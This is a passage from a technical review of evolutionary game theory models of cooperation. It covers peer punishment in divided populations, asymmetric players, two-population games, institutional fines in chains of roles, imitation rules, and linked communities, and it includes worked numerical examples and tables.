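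Such a reversal is possible only under narrow conditions. With these numbers, fewer than about one in 750 members of A can be defectors at the start. If 99% of A cooperates, about 35% of B must cooperate too, which makes 67% overall, more than the 60% a uniform population needs. Along the boundary, the overall share of cooperators always lies between b and one half, however uneven the start. A reversal therefore requires a uniform tipping point above one half, which means that the fine is below λ + 2k. In the earlier example, with a fine of 0.4, the uniform tipping point is exactly one half, so no uneven start can succeed with fewer cooperators. Random changes of strategy would also give A defectors to copy and so shorten the delay on which the reversal depends.

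### When chance plays a part

Feng and colleagues' remaining results are for finite populations, in which a strategy with low payoffs can still spread by chance. Players also sometimes change strategy at random, which modellers call mutation, so the population never settles permanently. Feng and colleagues therefore measure cooperation as the average share of cooperators over all possible states, weighted by how much time the population spends in each. They take this method from *Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026). They set the cost of punishing at 1, let the fine range from 0 to 5, and average the outcomes over three mutation rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two selection strengths (0.1 and 1).

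Selection strength, β, measures how closely imitation follows payoffs. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule in which a player copies another player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns. If the other player earns 1 more, the probability is about 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1.

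When the fine is small relative to the cost, Feng and colleagues find more cooperation in the divided population than in the uniform one. This advantage shrinks as the ratio γ/λ rises, and eventually the uniform population cooperates more. They conclude that heterogeneity makes weak punishment more effective.

A simpler explanation is that punishment helps cooperation only when γx − λ(1 − x) is positive. With a cost of 1 and a fine of 0, punishers lose 1 for every defector and the defectors lose nothing, so punishment only lowers cooperators' payoffs. The divided population punishes half as much and so loses less. With a fine of 0.5, punishment hurts cooperation until two thirds of the population cooperates. With a fine of 5, it helps once more than a sixth cooperates, and the population that punishes more then has the advantage.

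When mutations are rare, a uniform population spends almost all its time in either full cooperation or full defection. From Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the ratio of time spent in full cooperation to time spent in full defection is exp(βS), where S is the sum of cooperation's payoff advantage across all the mixed states. Fines and costs have equal weight in S, so punishment raises long-run cooperation only if the fine is larger than the cost.

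Feng and colleagues do not give r or the population size for these runs, so the table uses illustrative values: 50 players, groups of five, r = 3, β = 0.1 and a cost of 1. The divided population has two subsets of 25, and players imitate only members of their own subset. Each entry is the long-run share of cooperators.

| Fine | Uniform | Uniform, fine and cost halved | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
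| 0 | under 0.001% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 94% | 94% |

Feng and colleagues report that the divided population cooperates more than the uniform one at low fines and less at high fines. The switch comes at about the point where the fine equals the cost of punishing. A uniform population with half the fine and half the cost behaves nearly the same way as the divided one. With frequent mutation the populations would be more mixed and the switch could come at a different fine, but punishment would still help cooperation in each state if the fine exceeds the cost and harm it if the fine is lower.

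Without punishment, a uniform population of this size would cooperate 10% of the time. So over almost the whole range where the divided population does better than the uniform one, both would do better if they stopped punishing.

The labels themselves have some effect at the lowest fines, where the divided population cooperates 0.3% of the time and the half-punishing uniform population 0.07%. The divided population can stay for a while in states where one subset cooperates and the other defects. Chance also matters more when players imitate within a group of 25 instead of 50. With these values, both effects are tiny in absolute terms and almost disappear once fines are high enough for punishment to start working.

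### Cooperation and welfare

Han and colleagues review the mechanisms that sustain cooperation, such as reward, punishment, reciprocity and optional participation. They argue that the costs of these mechanisms can leave a population poorer even as cooperation rises, and conclude that an intervention should aim at social welfare and not at cooperation alone. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) makes the same case.

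Nguyen and colleagues work this out for an outside institution that rewards cooperators or punishes defectors. To punish a defector, the institution spends λ and the defector loses γ, so each punishment lowers welfare by γ + λ. Because the players don't fund the punishment, it never makes cooperation less attractive, as peer punishment can. A reward can be a pure transfer, in which the cooperator gains exactly what the institution spends and total welfare is unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to a target they can calculate, and that the incentives that maximise welfare differ systematically from those that minimise spending or maximise cooperation.

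*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the reward needed to reach a chosen level of cooperation. In the same population of 50, with r = 3 and β = 0.1, if half of what the institution spends is lost before it reaches the cooperators, every unit of reward wastes another unit. Each cooperator must then receive about 0.90 for the population to cooperate 90% of the time, and 1.39 for 99%. Full cooperation is worth 2 to each player, but the average payoff, net of what the institution spends, falls from about 0.99 at 90% cooperation to 0.61 at 99%. It is highest, at about 1.02, when the population cooperates 83% of the time.

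In the peer punishment game, the average payoff in a uniform population is

(r − 1)x − (N − 1)(γ + λ)x(1 − x).

The first term is the gain from the public good. The second is the total payoff lost to punishment, which is largest when cooperators and defectors are equally common. If a population is divided into two subsets of equal size that are equally cooperative, the second term is half as large as in a uniform population.

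With groups of five, r = 3, and both the fine and the cost set to 1, the average payoff is −1 in a uniform population where half the members cooperate and 0 in the divided population. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 1.

Feng and colleagues find that welfare is higher in the divided population at every value of γ/λ. As the ratio rises, welfare in both populations falls, climbs to a peak, and falls again. Judging by the formula, it falls at first because heavier fines take more from defectors without changing how many people cooperate, and rises once cooperation spreads and few defectors are left to punish. The second fall would come from mutation, which keeps producing defectors who each lose more, while cooperation has little room to grow. If 5% of a uniform population defects, raising the fine from 2 to 5 lowers the average payoff from 1.33 to 0.76. With the same share of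 defectors, the divided population's payoff would fall from 1.62 to 1.33, because that population punishes half as often.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that stable states with similar cooperation can differ substantially in net welfare. The divided and uniform populations differ this way when fines are high. The uniform one has slightly more cooperation, but the divided one has higher welfare. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to heterogeneity buffering welfare losses, but a uniform population with half the fine and half the cost would have exactly the same welfare as the divided one whenever their cooperation levels were equal.

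They also increase γ/λ in small steps and measure how often cooperation and welfare do not change in the same direction, which they call misalignment. Misalignment is more common in the divided population at every ratio, and most common at intermediate ratios.

This measure considers only the direction of change, so a tiny drop in welfare counts as much as a collapse. It also seems hard to reconcile with the welfare results. A heavier fine makes cooperation more attractive in every state, so cooperation should rise at every step, and a misaligned step should be one in which welfare falls. But average welfare falls at both the low and the high ratios, where Feng and colleagues report the least misalignment. Both findings could be true if a few combinations of mutation rate and selection strength produce steep falls and the others produce gentle rises. Misalignment may be higher in the divided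 population because punishment is weaker there, so cooperation needs a larger fine to take hold and fines keep reducing payoffs until it does.

### Structure or saving

To show that the structure of enforcement, and not only the saving on punishment, explains the gain in cooperation, Feng and colleagues would need to compare the divided population with a uniform one that has the same amount of punishment. They could halve both the fine and the cost of punishing, or have each cooperator toss a coin before punishing each defector. The equations show that halving the fine and cost matches the divided population exactly when both subsets are equally cooperative, and the table shows that the match stays close when chance plays a part.

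Part of their argument for structure relies on a description that doesn't match their own model. They write that uniform punishment keeps enforcement confined, while cross-subset punishment has a broader scope. But in the payoffs they define, a cooperator in the uniform population fines every defector in the group, while one in the divided population fines only some of them.

The description would fit a third arrangement, in which cooperators punish only defectors from their own subset. With equal subsets, this involves as much punishment as the cross-subset rule, so comparing the two isolates the effect of who punishes whom. With r = 3, a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, each subset under own-subset punishment has a tipping point at 67% cooperation and is unaffected by the other. If 90% of A and 50% of B cooperate at the start, A ends in full cooperation and B in full defection. Under cross-subset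 punishment, the same start leads both to full cooperation. If only 30% of B cooperates at the start, A still reaches full cooperation under own-subset punishment, but both subsets end in full defection under cross-subset punishment.

Structure therefore matters, but in a different way than Feng and colleagues propose. With cross-subset punishment, a cooperative subset can either bring the other to cooperation or fall into defection with it. A uniform population with the same fine and cost would reach full cooperation from both of these starts, since 70% of its members cooperate in the first and 60% in the second, and it needs only 50%.

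Limits on who meets whom can produce the opposite pattern to the one in the divided population. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) compared peer punishment in well-mixed populations and on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours. Mild punishment worked worse on the networks than in the well-mixed population, while strong punishment worked better and eliminated defectors.

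## Models in which the two subsets differ in payoff or role

In Feng and colleagues' model, the two subsets get the same return from the public good and face the same choice. But groups such as managers and staff, or rich and poor countries, also differ in what they gain from cooperating and in the jobs they do. The same strategy can then bring a gain in one subset and a loss in the other, so it begins to matter whom players copy.

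### Strong and weak players

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Pathways to Cooperation Emergent from Asymmetry in Heterogeneous Populations*, divide a population into strong and weak players who meet in pairs. If at least one player cooperates, both receive a benefit, which is larger for strong players than for weak ones. Cooperation costs a total of 1, which two cooperators split evenly and a lone cooperator pays in full.

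A player whose benefit is b earns b − 0.5 when both players cooperate, b − 1 as a lone cooperator, b as a defector who meets a cooperator, and nothing when both defect. If b is between 0.5 and 1, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If b is above 1, a lone cooperator still gains after bearing the whole cost, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. This is the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift that either could clear alone. When benefits are unequal, weak players can be in a prisoner's dilemma while the strong players they meet are in a snowdrift game.

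A player compares payoffs with a random member of the whole population, strong or weak, and may copy that member's choice. Guo and colleagues use the exponential copying rule described earlier with a selection strength of 10, so a player has a 0.73 probability of copying someone who earns 0.1 more. Labels never change, so a weak defector who copies a strong cooperator becomes a weak cooperator.

In a well-mixed population, defection takes over if strong players face a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the mix of strong and weak. If strong players face a snowdrift game, cooperation rises with their share of the population. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a benefit of 0.8 for weak players and 1.6 for strong ones. At these values a weak player never gains by cooperating, and a strong player gains only while less than 54.5% of the whole population cooperates. Solving their equations with 20%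 strong players shows that 96% of the strong and 26% of the weak cooperate, or 40% overall. With 80% strong players, 56% of the strong and 49% of the weak cooperate, or 54.5% overall, the same as in a population of strong players only.

The results change on a square lattice. Guo and colleagues placed 10,000 strong and weak players at random positions on a grid, with about half of them cooperating at the start. Each player plays its four nearest neighbours, then compares its total payoff with that of one neighbour. They ran the simulations for 100,000 steps and measured the level of cooperation over the last 5,000.

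When weak players get a benefit of 0.85 and strong players get 1.7, cooperation dies out if everyone is weak. If everyone is strong, cooperators and defectors are about equally common. But if half the players are strong, most players of both types cooperate. This peak in cooperation at intermediate shares of strong players depends on moderate inequality. When strong players gain three times as much as weak ones, the peak no longer occurs in cases where both types play a snowdrift game. At still larger multiples, cooperation simply rises with the share of strong players.

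Guo and colleagues explain the peak with snapshots of the final state, in which weak players separate strong defectors from clusters of cooperators. This could work because defection usually earns weak players too little to be worth copying. With benefits of 0.85 for weak players and 1.7 for strong ones, a strong cooperator earns 0.7 from each defecting neighbour and 1.2 from each cooperating one, so at least 2.8 from its four neighbours. A weak defector earns 0.85 from each cooperating neighbour, or 2.55 from three. Unless all four of its neighbours cooperate, it therefore earns less than any strong cooperator, who has little reason to copy it. A strong defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 5.1, more than any cooperator next to it can earn, so defection spreads easily from there.

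The peak does not depend on keeping the numbers of strong and weak players fixed. Guo and colleagues also let players change type at random with a probability of 0.01 per round. Populations that began all weak, all strong or mixed ended with the same levels of cooperation, in line with those for a fixed half-and-half population.

Unequal returns can also promote cooperation in the public goods game. In *Evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations with asymmetric payoff distribution*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) let strong players take a larger share of the pool than weak ones. They found that this can promote cooperation in a well-mixed population, and that cooperation in each subset helps it to grow in the other. A simple calculation suggests one reason. With r = 3, a player who takes more than a third of the pool gets back more than one unit for each unit contributed, and so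 gains by contributing even if nobody else does. With equal shares in a group of five, each player would get back only 0.6 units.

In a lattice model, He and colleagues found that unequal shares could raise or lower cooperation, depending on how many players were strong and how much extra they took. When they varied how often strong and weak neighbours interacted, moderate rates supported cooperation best.

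Earlier work on lattices also favours moderate inequality. *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (2011) divides the public good unequally among players on three kinds of regular network, with shares that follow either a uniform distribution or a much more unequal exponential one. Summarising this line of work, Perc and colleagues report that unequal shares promote cooperation and that the uniform distribution does better than the exponential one, unlike in games between pairs. Neither distribution divides the players into two subsets, so the benefit of moderate inequality does not require two distinct classes of player.

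### When A meets only B

In Guo and colleagues' model, anyone can meet anyone, whereas in a strict two-population game, members of A play only against members of B, as buyers deal with sellers. *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms* (Rocha, 2016) shows how much this restriction matters in a game with the same payoffs as Guo and colleagues' snowdrift game.

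Rocha rescales the payoffs to depend only on the cost ratio s = c/(2b − c), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 − s and the defector earns 1 + s. A single population playing this game settles at a cooperator share of 1 − s, which is 70% at s = 0.3.

With two populations, A and B, 70% cooperation in both is still an equilibrium, but it is a saddle. If cooperation in A is slightly above 70%, defecting gives the higher payoff in B. Cooperation in B then falls, which gives cooperating the higher payoff in A. The process ends with everyone cooperating in one population and everyone defecting in the other. With cross-subset punishment, by contrast, cooperation in one subset encouraged cooperation in the other.

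The lopsided outcome is unfair, but its average payoff is the same as under full cooperation. At s = 0.3, cooperators earn 0.7 and defectors earn 1.3, an average of 1. A single population at its equilibrium averages only 0.91, because two defectors sometimes meet.

Rocha tests two ways of doing this with punishment. In the first, punishers are a separate strategy. They cooperate with cooperators and fine each defector γ, which reduces their own payoff by λ. Defectors disappear from both populations and do not return if punishers make up more than s/γ of each population once the defectors are gone. This threshold is 60% when s = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

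One of Rocha's runs shows that punishers protect the other population but not their own. Population 1 starts with 79% punishers, 20% cooperators and 1% defectors, and population 2 with 49% punishers, 41% cooperators and 10% defectors. Defectors take over population 1 despite its many punishers, because only the punishers of population 2 can fine them, and there are too few of those.

Even when the defectors disappear, nothing keeps the punishers' share above the threshold. Hauert and colleagues found the same weakness in the public goods game.

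In the second method there are no separate punishers, and each cooperator punishes a defector with a fixed probability. If the expected fine (the fine times the probability) is larger than s, a player does better to cooperate with a cooperator than to defect. If the expected cost of punishing is smaller than 1 − s, a player also does better to cooperate with a defector. When both conditions hold in both populations, cooperation is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and it spreads from any starting mixture. Punishment cannot do this in Feng and colleagues' public goods game, because full defection is always stable there.

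If the fine is too small, the lopsided outcome returns. If the fine is large enough but punishing costs too much, either full cooperation or full defection can win. Rocha gives an example with s = 0.7, a fine of 0.9, a cost of 0.4 and punishment probabilities of 0.85 and 0.80. If 66% of population 1 and 19% of population 2 cooperate at the start, everyone ends up defecting. If 67% of population 1 cooperates instead, everyone ends up cooperating. Rocha also simulated 30,000 players in each population, starting halfway between these two points, and 61 of 100 runs ended in full cooperation and 39 in full defection.

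Rocha concludes that the second method is more robust because it eliminates defectors from any mixed starting state. That is true when punishment lowers defectors' payoffs enough and punishers' payoffs little enough, but not in the example just given. Some of the method's robustness also comes from assuming that there are no second-order free riders.

### Fining the defector or the first in line

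Subsets can also do different jobs. *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional linear division of labour* (Nirjhor and Nakamaru, 2023) models a chain of roles, each with its own large population. Industrial waste treatment in Japan motivates the model. The waste passes from one specialist company to the next, and each is paid to do its part of the treatment. A company that dumps the waste illegally keeps the money, but the dumping harms everyone in the chain.

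In the model, one random player from each role takes part. A cooperator pays the cost of the job and passes the work on. A defector keeps what came from upstream and stops the chain, and every player then loses the same amount, called the damage. If the damage is smaller than the cost of a job, players in that role would rather defect. The benefit each role receives from the one before is the same whether a player cooperates or defects, so it cancels out of the comparison, as the public good did earlier, and only costs, damage and fines matter. Players imitate only others in their own role.

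An outside authority imposes the fines, so punishing costs the players nothing. Under one system, it fines the actual defector, whom it catches only with some probability. Under the other, it always fines the first role when the chain breaks, whoever defected. The second system needs no investigation because a missing final product shows that the chain broke.

Suppose there are two roles, with a cost of cooperating of 5 for A and 20 for B, and damage of 3. If the expected fine for the actual defector is 10, A's players cooperate because the fine exceeds their cost of 5, while B's players defect because the fine plus the damage is 13, less than their cost of 20. If the expected fine is 18, full cooperation becomes stable. Fining A for every failure does not produce cooperation, however large the fine. B's players never pay it, so they prefer to defect. A's players then pay it whether or not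 they cooperate, so they save 5 by defecting as well.

For longer chains in which every role would rather defect, Nirjhor and Nakamaru's stability conditions come to this:

| State | No fines | Fine the actual defector | Always fine the first role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first role defects, so nothing starts | Stable | Stable if the expected fine is too low | Stable |
| Early roles cooperate and a later one defects | Unstable | Stable if the expected fine covers the early roles' costs but is too low for the later one | Unstable |
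| Every role cooperates | Unstable | Stable if the expected fine plus the damage exceeds every role's cost | Unstable |

The case in the middle row can occur only if costs rise at some point along the chain. In one simulation, the costs of ten roles rise from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, the damage is 3 and the expected fine is 24. The first four roles cooperate, the fifth defects, and the other five never receive any work.

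Fining the first role can work if only that role would rather defect. Nirjhor and Nakamaru simulate ten roles with costs falling from 50 to 5 and damage of 48. From the second role on, the damage is larger than the cost, so players cooperate if everyone else does. Full cooperation is then stable if the first role's fine exceeds 2. If the authority fines the actual defector instead, the expected fine must exceed 2 for the same stability, so the fine itself must exceed 2,000 if the authority catches one defector in a thousand.

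When the first role is fined for a defection in any role, cooperation is harder to start than to keep. A first-role player who cooperates escapes the fine only if all nine other roles cooperate too. If half the players in each role cooperate, the chance of that is 1 in 512, so the fine gives the first role almost no reason to cooperate. In the simulations, this system led to full cooperation only when nearly everyone cooperated at the start. Fining the actual defector worked even when only 0.1% of the players in each role cooperated at the start, once the expected fine was above the first role's cost of 50.

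*The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional division of labour* (Nirjhor and Nakamaru, 2023) replaces the chain with a tree, in which one role can pass work to several others, as in a government or a supply chain. Fining the first role again fails to stabilise full cooperation when every role would rather defect. Fining the actual defector can stabilise it, or can leave one branch working while another has stopped. In one example with seven roles, an expected fine of 58 is enough to sustain cooperation in the first role, one of its two branches and one of that branch's two offshoots. The other offshoot and the whole second branch fail because their costs are too high. The same fine can therefore have different effects in subsets with different costs.

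### Whom players copy

In the models of Feng and colleagues, Rocha, and Nirjhor and Nakamaru, players copy only members of their own subset. In Guo and colleagues' model, they copy anyone. The second rule lets a strategy spread into a subset where it does not pay, as the well-mixed version of that model shows when the copying rule changes and everything else stays the same:

| Strong players | Who copies whom | Strong who cooperate | Weak who cooperate | Overall |
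|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Anyone | 96% | 26% | 40% |
| 20% | Own subset only | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | Anyone | 56% | 49% | 54.5% |
| 80% | Own subset only | 68% | 0% | 54.5% |

When 20% of players are strong, copying across subsets doubles cooperation. The extra cooperators are weak players, who earn about 0, less than the 0.32 that weak defectors earn. They cooperate because they copy strong cooperators, who earn 0.80. When 80% of players are strong, copying across subsets changes which players cooperate but has almost no effect on how many do.

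Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, make a related comparison for public goods games in which players contribute different amounts. They call an updating rule extrinsic if players copy others based on those others' payoffs, and intrinsic if players consider only their own. An intrinsic player might compare its payoff with what it would earn by switching (introspection) or with a target (aspiration).

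They prove that under two common extrinsic rules, cooperation cannot exceed one half in the long run if every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state and mutation favours neither choice. If all payoffs were equal, each strategy would be used half the time, and higher payoffs for defectors can only move the balance towards defection.

This holds even when r is greater than N, so that contributing raises a player's own payoff. Defectors in a mixed group still earn more than cooperators, so players copy them, and in a group of five with r = 6 each player who switches to defection lowers their own payoff by 0.2. Across 28,000 parameter settings for each of the two extrinsic rules, cooperation never exceeded one half. Under introspection, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the settings with r above N and in none with r below N.

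The ceiling would remain even if individuals copied only their own kind, because a defector earns more than an otherwise identical cooperator in the same group, so it is not mainly due to the subsets. It also depends on the whole population playing a single game. In a large population that forms many random groups, imitation favours cooperation when r exceeds N, as Hauert showed. Foster and colleagues do show that changing the updating rule can reverse a game's result even when its payoffs stay the same.

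Under introspection dynamics, the two subsets don't influence each other in a public goods game without punishment. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows that each player's long-run probability of cooperating in such a game depends only on that player's own contribution and multiplier. For example, in groups of five with contributions of 1, a selection strength of 5 and no mutation, players with a multiplier of 6 cooperate 73% of the time and players with a multiplier of 3 cooperate 12% of the time, whatever the mix. Fines would change this, because a player who might be fined has to consider how many others cooperate.

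*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) directly tests copying within and across subsets in a climate model. A fifth of the countries are rich, with four times the wealth of the poor ones. Countries form groups of six, and each country may contribute a tenth of its wealth towards a target. If a group misses the target, its members risk losing everything they have left, and this risk falls as more groups succeed. A homophily parameter ranges from 0, where countries copy any other country, to 1, where they copy only their own wealth class.

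When countries copy anyone, about 83% of rich and 78% of poor countries contribute, and 84% of groups reach the target. Group success rises by less than 1% as homophily increases to 0.5, then falls by 25% as homophily increases to 1. When homophily is 1, rich countries still contribute, but only about a quarter of poor ones do, because poor countries had been contributing largely by copying rich ones.

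Copying within a subset sometimes works better than copying across subsets. *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) reports that homophily can prevent catastrophic warming when the environment starts in a poor state, if poor countries can afford to act and agree to break away from the strategy of the rich. Whether separation helps seems to depend on the strategy of the subset that others would copy.

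The choice also matters for cross-subset punishment. In the earlier example with equal subsets, r = 3, a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2, the population reached full cooperation from a start with 99.99% of A and 15% of B cooperating. Leaving aside the return from the others' contributions, which is the same for everyone, a cooperator in A loses 0.74 on average at the start, made up of 0.4 from contributing and 0.34 from punishing B. A defector in B loses only 0.6 in fines. If players could copy across the labels, A's cooperators would therefore immediately begin copying B's defectors, and cooperation in A would collapse before cooperation in B could recover.

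## Models of communities that rarely mix

These models divide the population into communities whose members play only with one another, whereas in models with labels anyone can meet anyone. Members occasionally compare themselves with outsiders. Defectors still earn more than cooperators in any community that contains both, but a community of cooperators earns more than a community of defectors. Cooperation can spread if contact between communities lets this advantage affect which strategies people adopt.

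### Behind in each community, ahead overall

If two communities of ten each play a single public goods game with r = 3, defectors can earn more than cooperators within each community but less on average across both. For example, the first community might have nine cooperators and one defector, and the second one cooperator and nine defectors. In the first, everyone receives 2.7 from the pool, so the cooperators, who each contribute 1, earn 1.7 and the defector earns 2.7. In the second, everyone receives 0.3, so the cooperator loses 0.7 and the defectors gain 0.3. Across both communities, cooperators earn 1.46 on average and defectors 0.54, because most cooperators live in the community with the larger payout and most defectors live in the other.

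Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A trend that holds in every group can turn round when the groups are combined. Suppose that each player leaves 1 descendant plus a number equal to the payoff:

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| First community | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24.3 of 28 (87%) |
| Second community | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.3 of 12 (2.5%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24.6 of 40 (61.5%) |

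*Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* splits the overall change in the share of cooperators into two parts. The first is the average change within groups, where the mean share falls from 50% to about 45%. The second measures how strongly a group's share of cooperators is associated with its growth, and it adds 17 percentage points.

The gain does not last if the communities stay apart. In the same example, the overall share of cooperators reaches 71% in the second generation and 73% in the third, then drops to 69% in the fourth as defectors take over the first community. *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012) describes a simulation with the same rise and fall, in which the gain peaked at 14 generations and was smaller when individuals moved around more. So cooperation has to spread from the successful community before defectors multiply there. This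 can happen if everyone periodically mixes and forms new groups, or if outsiders copy the community's members.

Merging the communities completely does not help cooperators either. If the 20 players formed one group, each would receive 1.5, so cooperators would net 0.5 after contributing and defectors would keep the full 1.5. There would be no second community to offset the cooperators' lower payoff. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) shows that defection wins in a group containing the whole population even when r is larger than the group size, because defectors still earn more than cooperators.

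### Twenty communities with punishers

In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, Kaiping and colleagues simulated this kind of contact among 20 communities of ten, with r = 3. Players may defect, contribute without punishing, or contribute and punish. The payoff formulas divide the fine of 16 and the punishment cost of 5 by ten, so each punisher takes γ = 1.6 from each defector and loses λ = 0.5 in doing so. Punishers fine only defectors in their own community, the reverse of cross-subset punishment.

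At every time step, two members of each community compare payoffs and one replaces the other, with the higher earner more likely to survive. An average of x cross-updating steps follow, and in each one, two players drawn from all 200 do the same, regardless of community. Players play only within their own community, so these steps are the only contact between communities. Mutation is frequent, at a rate of 0.06.

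When x = 0, the model's 20 communities play the same small game in isolation, and defection dominates. Kaiping and colleagues did not simulate a single merged population of 200. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of giving separate communities some contact, but not how 20 linked communities would compare with one large population.

As x rises from zero, cooperation first falls slightly, because cross-updating brings defectors back to communities that had lost them. It then climbs well above its starting level. Plain cooperators increase first, followed by punishers, which keep increasing to higher values of x. When x is high, cooperation falls again and the population settles near two defectors for every punisher. Kaiping and colleagues used x = 10 for most of their other runs, which makes cross-updating a third of all updating, so the amount of contact that helps cooperation is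 not especially small.

The middle part of this path follows from the payoffs. Inside a community without punishers, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, so the cooperator wins 27% of the time when the two compare payoffs. But a cooperator from a fully cooperative community earns 2 and a defector from a fully defecting one earns nothing, so in a cross-updating step between them the cooperator wins 88% of the time. Even a cooperator alone among nine defectors, who loses 0.7, wins 33% of the time against a defector from a fully defecting community, compared with 27% against a defector from its own.

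Plain cooperators cannot keep their gains, because a lone defector among nine of them earns 2.7 and soon multiplies. A lone defector among nine punishers pays 14.4 in fines and disappears almost at once. Punishers, however, have great difficulty getting started among defectors. A lone punisher among nine defectors earns 3.9 less than they do and wins only 2% of comparisons with them. In a community made up only of punishers and defectors, at least three of the ten must punish before punishing pays better than defecting. Punishers can get started more easily in communities of plain cooperators, where they are at almost no disadvantage while defectors are rare. Once punishers fill a community, defectors from outside rarely establish themselves there.

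This protection can weaken from within. In the simulations, a rise in punishers usually led to a rise in plain cooperators, who avoid the cost of punishing, and this in turn led to a rise in defectors. When cross-updating is very frequent, each community's membership changes from step to step and most communities contain a mixture of strategies, which favors defectors. Punishers are still much more common than in a well-mixed population, because a community they dominate remains hard to invade.

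### When a better public good does not help

Raising r favoured defection. In an isolated community r has no effect, because all members receive the same amount from the pool, and that amount cancels when they compare payoffs. It does not cancel when members of different communities compare payoffs, and Kaiping and colleagues found that cooperative strategies did well only when r was low enough to make the public good barely worth producing.

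The two-community example suggests the opposite, because its cooperators' average lead is 0.64r − 1, which grows with r. Kaiping and colleagues do not identify the mechanism behind their result. Defectors who live among plain cooperators may be part of the cause. At r = 8, one defector among nine cooperators earns 7.2, while a cooperator in a half-cooperative community earns 3, so the defector would win nearly every comparison with such players and spread defection to their communities. However, its nine cooperating neighbours would also win most of their comparisons with these players, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

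A second change that enlarges the pool had a similar effect. Kaiping and colleagues replaced the punishers with "monitors", who fine defectors and also force them to contribute. This slightly reduced defection in a single community but slightly increased it in linked communities over a middle range of punishment costs.

Their results also depend on having many communities. Contact can spread cooperation only if some community is cooperative when the contact happens. If each community were mostly cooperative 5% of the time, independently of the others, there would be at least one mostly cooperative community 64% of the time among 20 communities, but only 10% of the time among two. Linking two such communities could therefore do much less to spread cooperation than linking 20.

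Kaiping, Cox and Sluckin (2016), in *Cooperation and punishment in community-structured populations with migration*, compared isolated communities with communities linked in three ways, to separate the effect of movement from the effect of success. When migration did not depend on payoffs, the switch between cooperation and defection came at about the same parameter values as in isolation. When individuals with higher payoffs were more likely to place offspring in other communities, cooperation survived in more cases. When whole communities replaced one another according to their average payoffs, cooperation survived over a far larger region, covering much of the parameter space.

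### Fixation and the critical ratio

Simulations such as these cover one set of parameter values at a time. To get a general rule, theorists usually calculate a single mutant's fixation probability, the chance that its strategy eventually takes over the whole population. If payoffs had no effect, each member of a population of 100 would have the same chance of its strategy taking over, so the mutant's chance would be 1 in 100. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) uses this neutral value as the benchmark, so selection favours cooperation if one cooperator among defectors has a better chance than that. A stricter test also requires one defector among cooperators to have a worse chance than the neutral value.

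Under this definition, selection can favour cooperation even if a lone cooperator fails nearly every time, since a 1.1% chance of success is enough. Most exact results also assume weak selection, in which payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is the point at which this small effect changes from reducing the cooperator's chances to improving them.

Pires and Broom (2024) worked out this ratio in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* for M communities of Q members each. Every individual has a home, and at each step either stays there or visits a neighbouring community. Groups form from whoever is present. Pires and Broom studied the limit in which individuals almost never leave home.

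When mixing is rare enough, a new strategy either takes over its community or dies out before anyone arrives from outside, so each community contains a single strategy most of the time. Occasionally a cooperator enters a defecting community, or a defector enters a cooperating one, and the newcomer's strategy either spreads or dies out. Cooperation succeeds if its advantage in entering other communities outweighs its disadvantage once inside.

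This also explains why the pattern of links between communities does not affect the critical ratio. A community can change strategy only through a link to a community with the other strategy, and strategies can spread in both directions across each such link. The odds that the next change adds a cooperating community rather than removes one are the same on every such link. The network therefore affects how soon the next change happens, but not the odds of its direction. A ring, a star and a complete network of equally large communities all have the same critical ratio.

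### How large must the reward be?

Pires and Broom concentrated on a strict version of the public goods game, in which a contributor pays K and the other members of the group share a reward V. Contributors gain nothing from their own gift. Selection favours cooperation if

V/K > (Q − 1) × [1 − 2/(MQ)] / [1 − 2(Q − 1)/(MQ)].

With very many communities, the reward needed is Q − 1 times the cost, where Q is the number of members in each community. With two communities, it is (Q − 1)² times the cost. Two communities of five therefore need a reward 16 times the cost, and two communities of ten need one 81 times the cost, compared with 9 times for a large number of communities of ten.

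In the ordinary game contributors do get part of their own contribution back. Putting its payoffs into the weak-selection formula of Pires and Broom gives the condition

r > 1 + (Q − 2)M / [2(M − 1)],

so r must exceed Q − 1 when there are two communities:

| Community size | Two communities | Five | Twenty | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.88 | 2.58 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.21 | 5 |

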